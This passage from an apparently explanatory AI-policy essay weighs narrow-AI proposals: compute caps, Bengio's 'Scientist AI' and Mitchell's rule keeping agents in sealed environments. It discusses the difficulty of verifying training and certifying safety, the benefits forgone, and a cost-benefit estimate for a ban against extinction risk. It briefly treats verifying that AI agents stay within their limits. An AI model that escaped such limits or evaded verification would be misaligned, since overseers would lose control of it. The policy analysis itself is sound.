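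3^5 = 243

A model trained at the cap would then be as capable as one that needs 243 times as much computing with today's methods. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would also affect large but harmless systems.

With Scientist AI, inspectors would have to verify how developers had trained the system. They would need access to the training itself, because a finished network doesn't come with a reliable record of what its developers rewarded. Researchers could disprove a claim of safety by finding a dangerous predictor, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that certifying a predictor as safe is harder. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits, which implies that existing methods are inadequate.

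Verification is therefore most practical for the narrowest systems and the largest training runs. A treaty could start with those, but many of the systems people disagree about are in between.

### The benefits forgone

General-purpose AI has already produced results that a policy of building only narrow systems might have prevented. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. They also report that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks, and that it found nearly a thousand security weaknesses in Linux and drafted fixes. AI companies reported several of these results themselves, so other researchers may still find faults in them.

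How much people would lose depends on the proposal. With a successful Scientist AI, they might keep much of the mathematics, because it could judge possible proofs and a separate program could check them. It would be less suited to migrating a large program, which involves repeatedly writing code, running it and correcting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues' rule might allow this work if the agent stayed inside a sealed environment. A society with only narrow systems would probably lose most of the list.

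One reply is that stopping now would leave existing AI available. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls to about a quarter of its previous level each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. People could get much more out of AI even if nobody built a more capable model. But this reply assumes that we keep today's general-purpose models, so it supports stopping before AGI rather than going back to narrow AI.

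Cheaper AI would help attackers too. Genewein and colleagues note that defenders against cyberattacks may need the most capable models available. A country that held back from building such models while others didn't could lose protection as well as income.

A rough calculation gives the level of danger that would justify the loss. Suppose general agents would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and holding back delayed this by ten years. The delay would cost 10 million lives. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than:

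10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125%, or 1 in 800

Many researchers in the surveys that Bengio and colleagues cite put the danger well above that, though a delay would remove only part of it. The length of the delay also matters, since a century-long ban would have to reduce the chance by more than 1 in 80. This is a good reason to set conditions for ending a ban, as the 2025 statement did.
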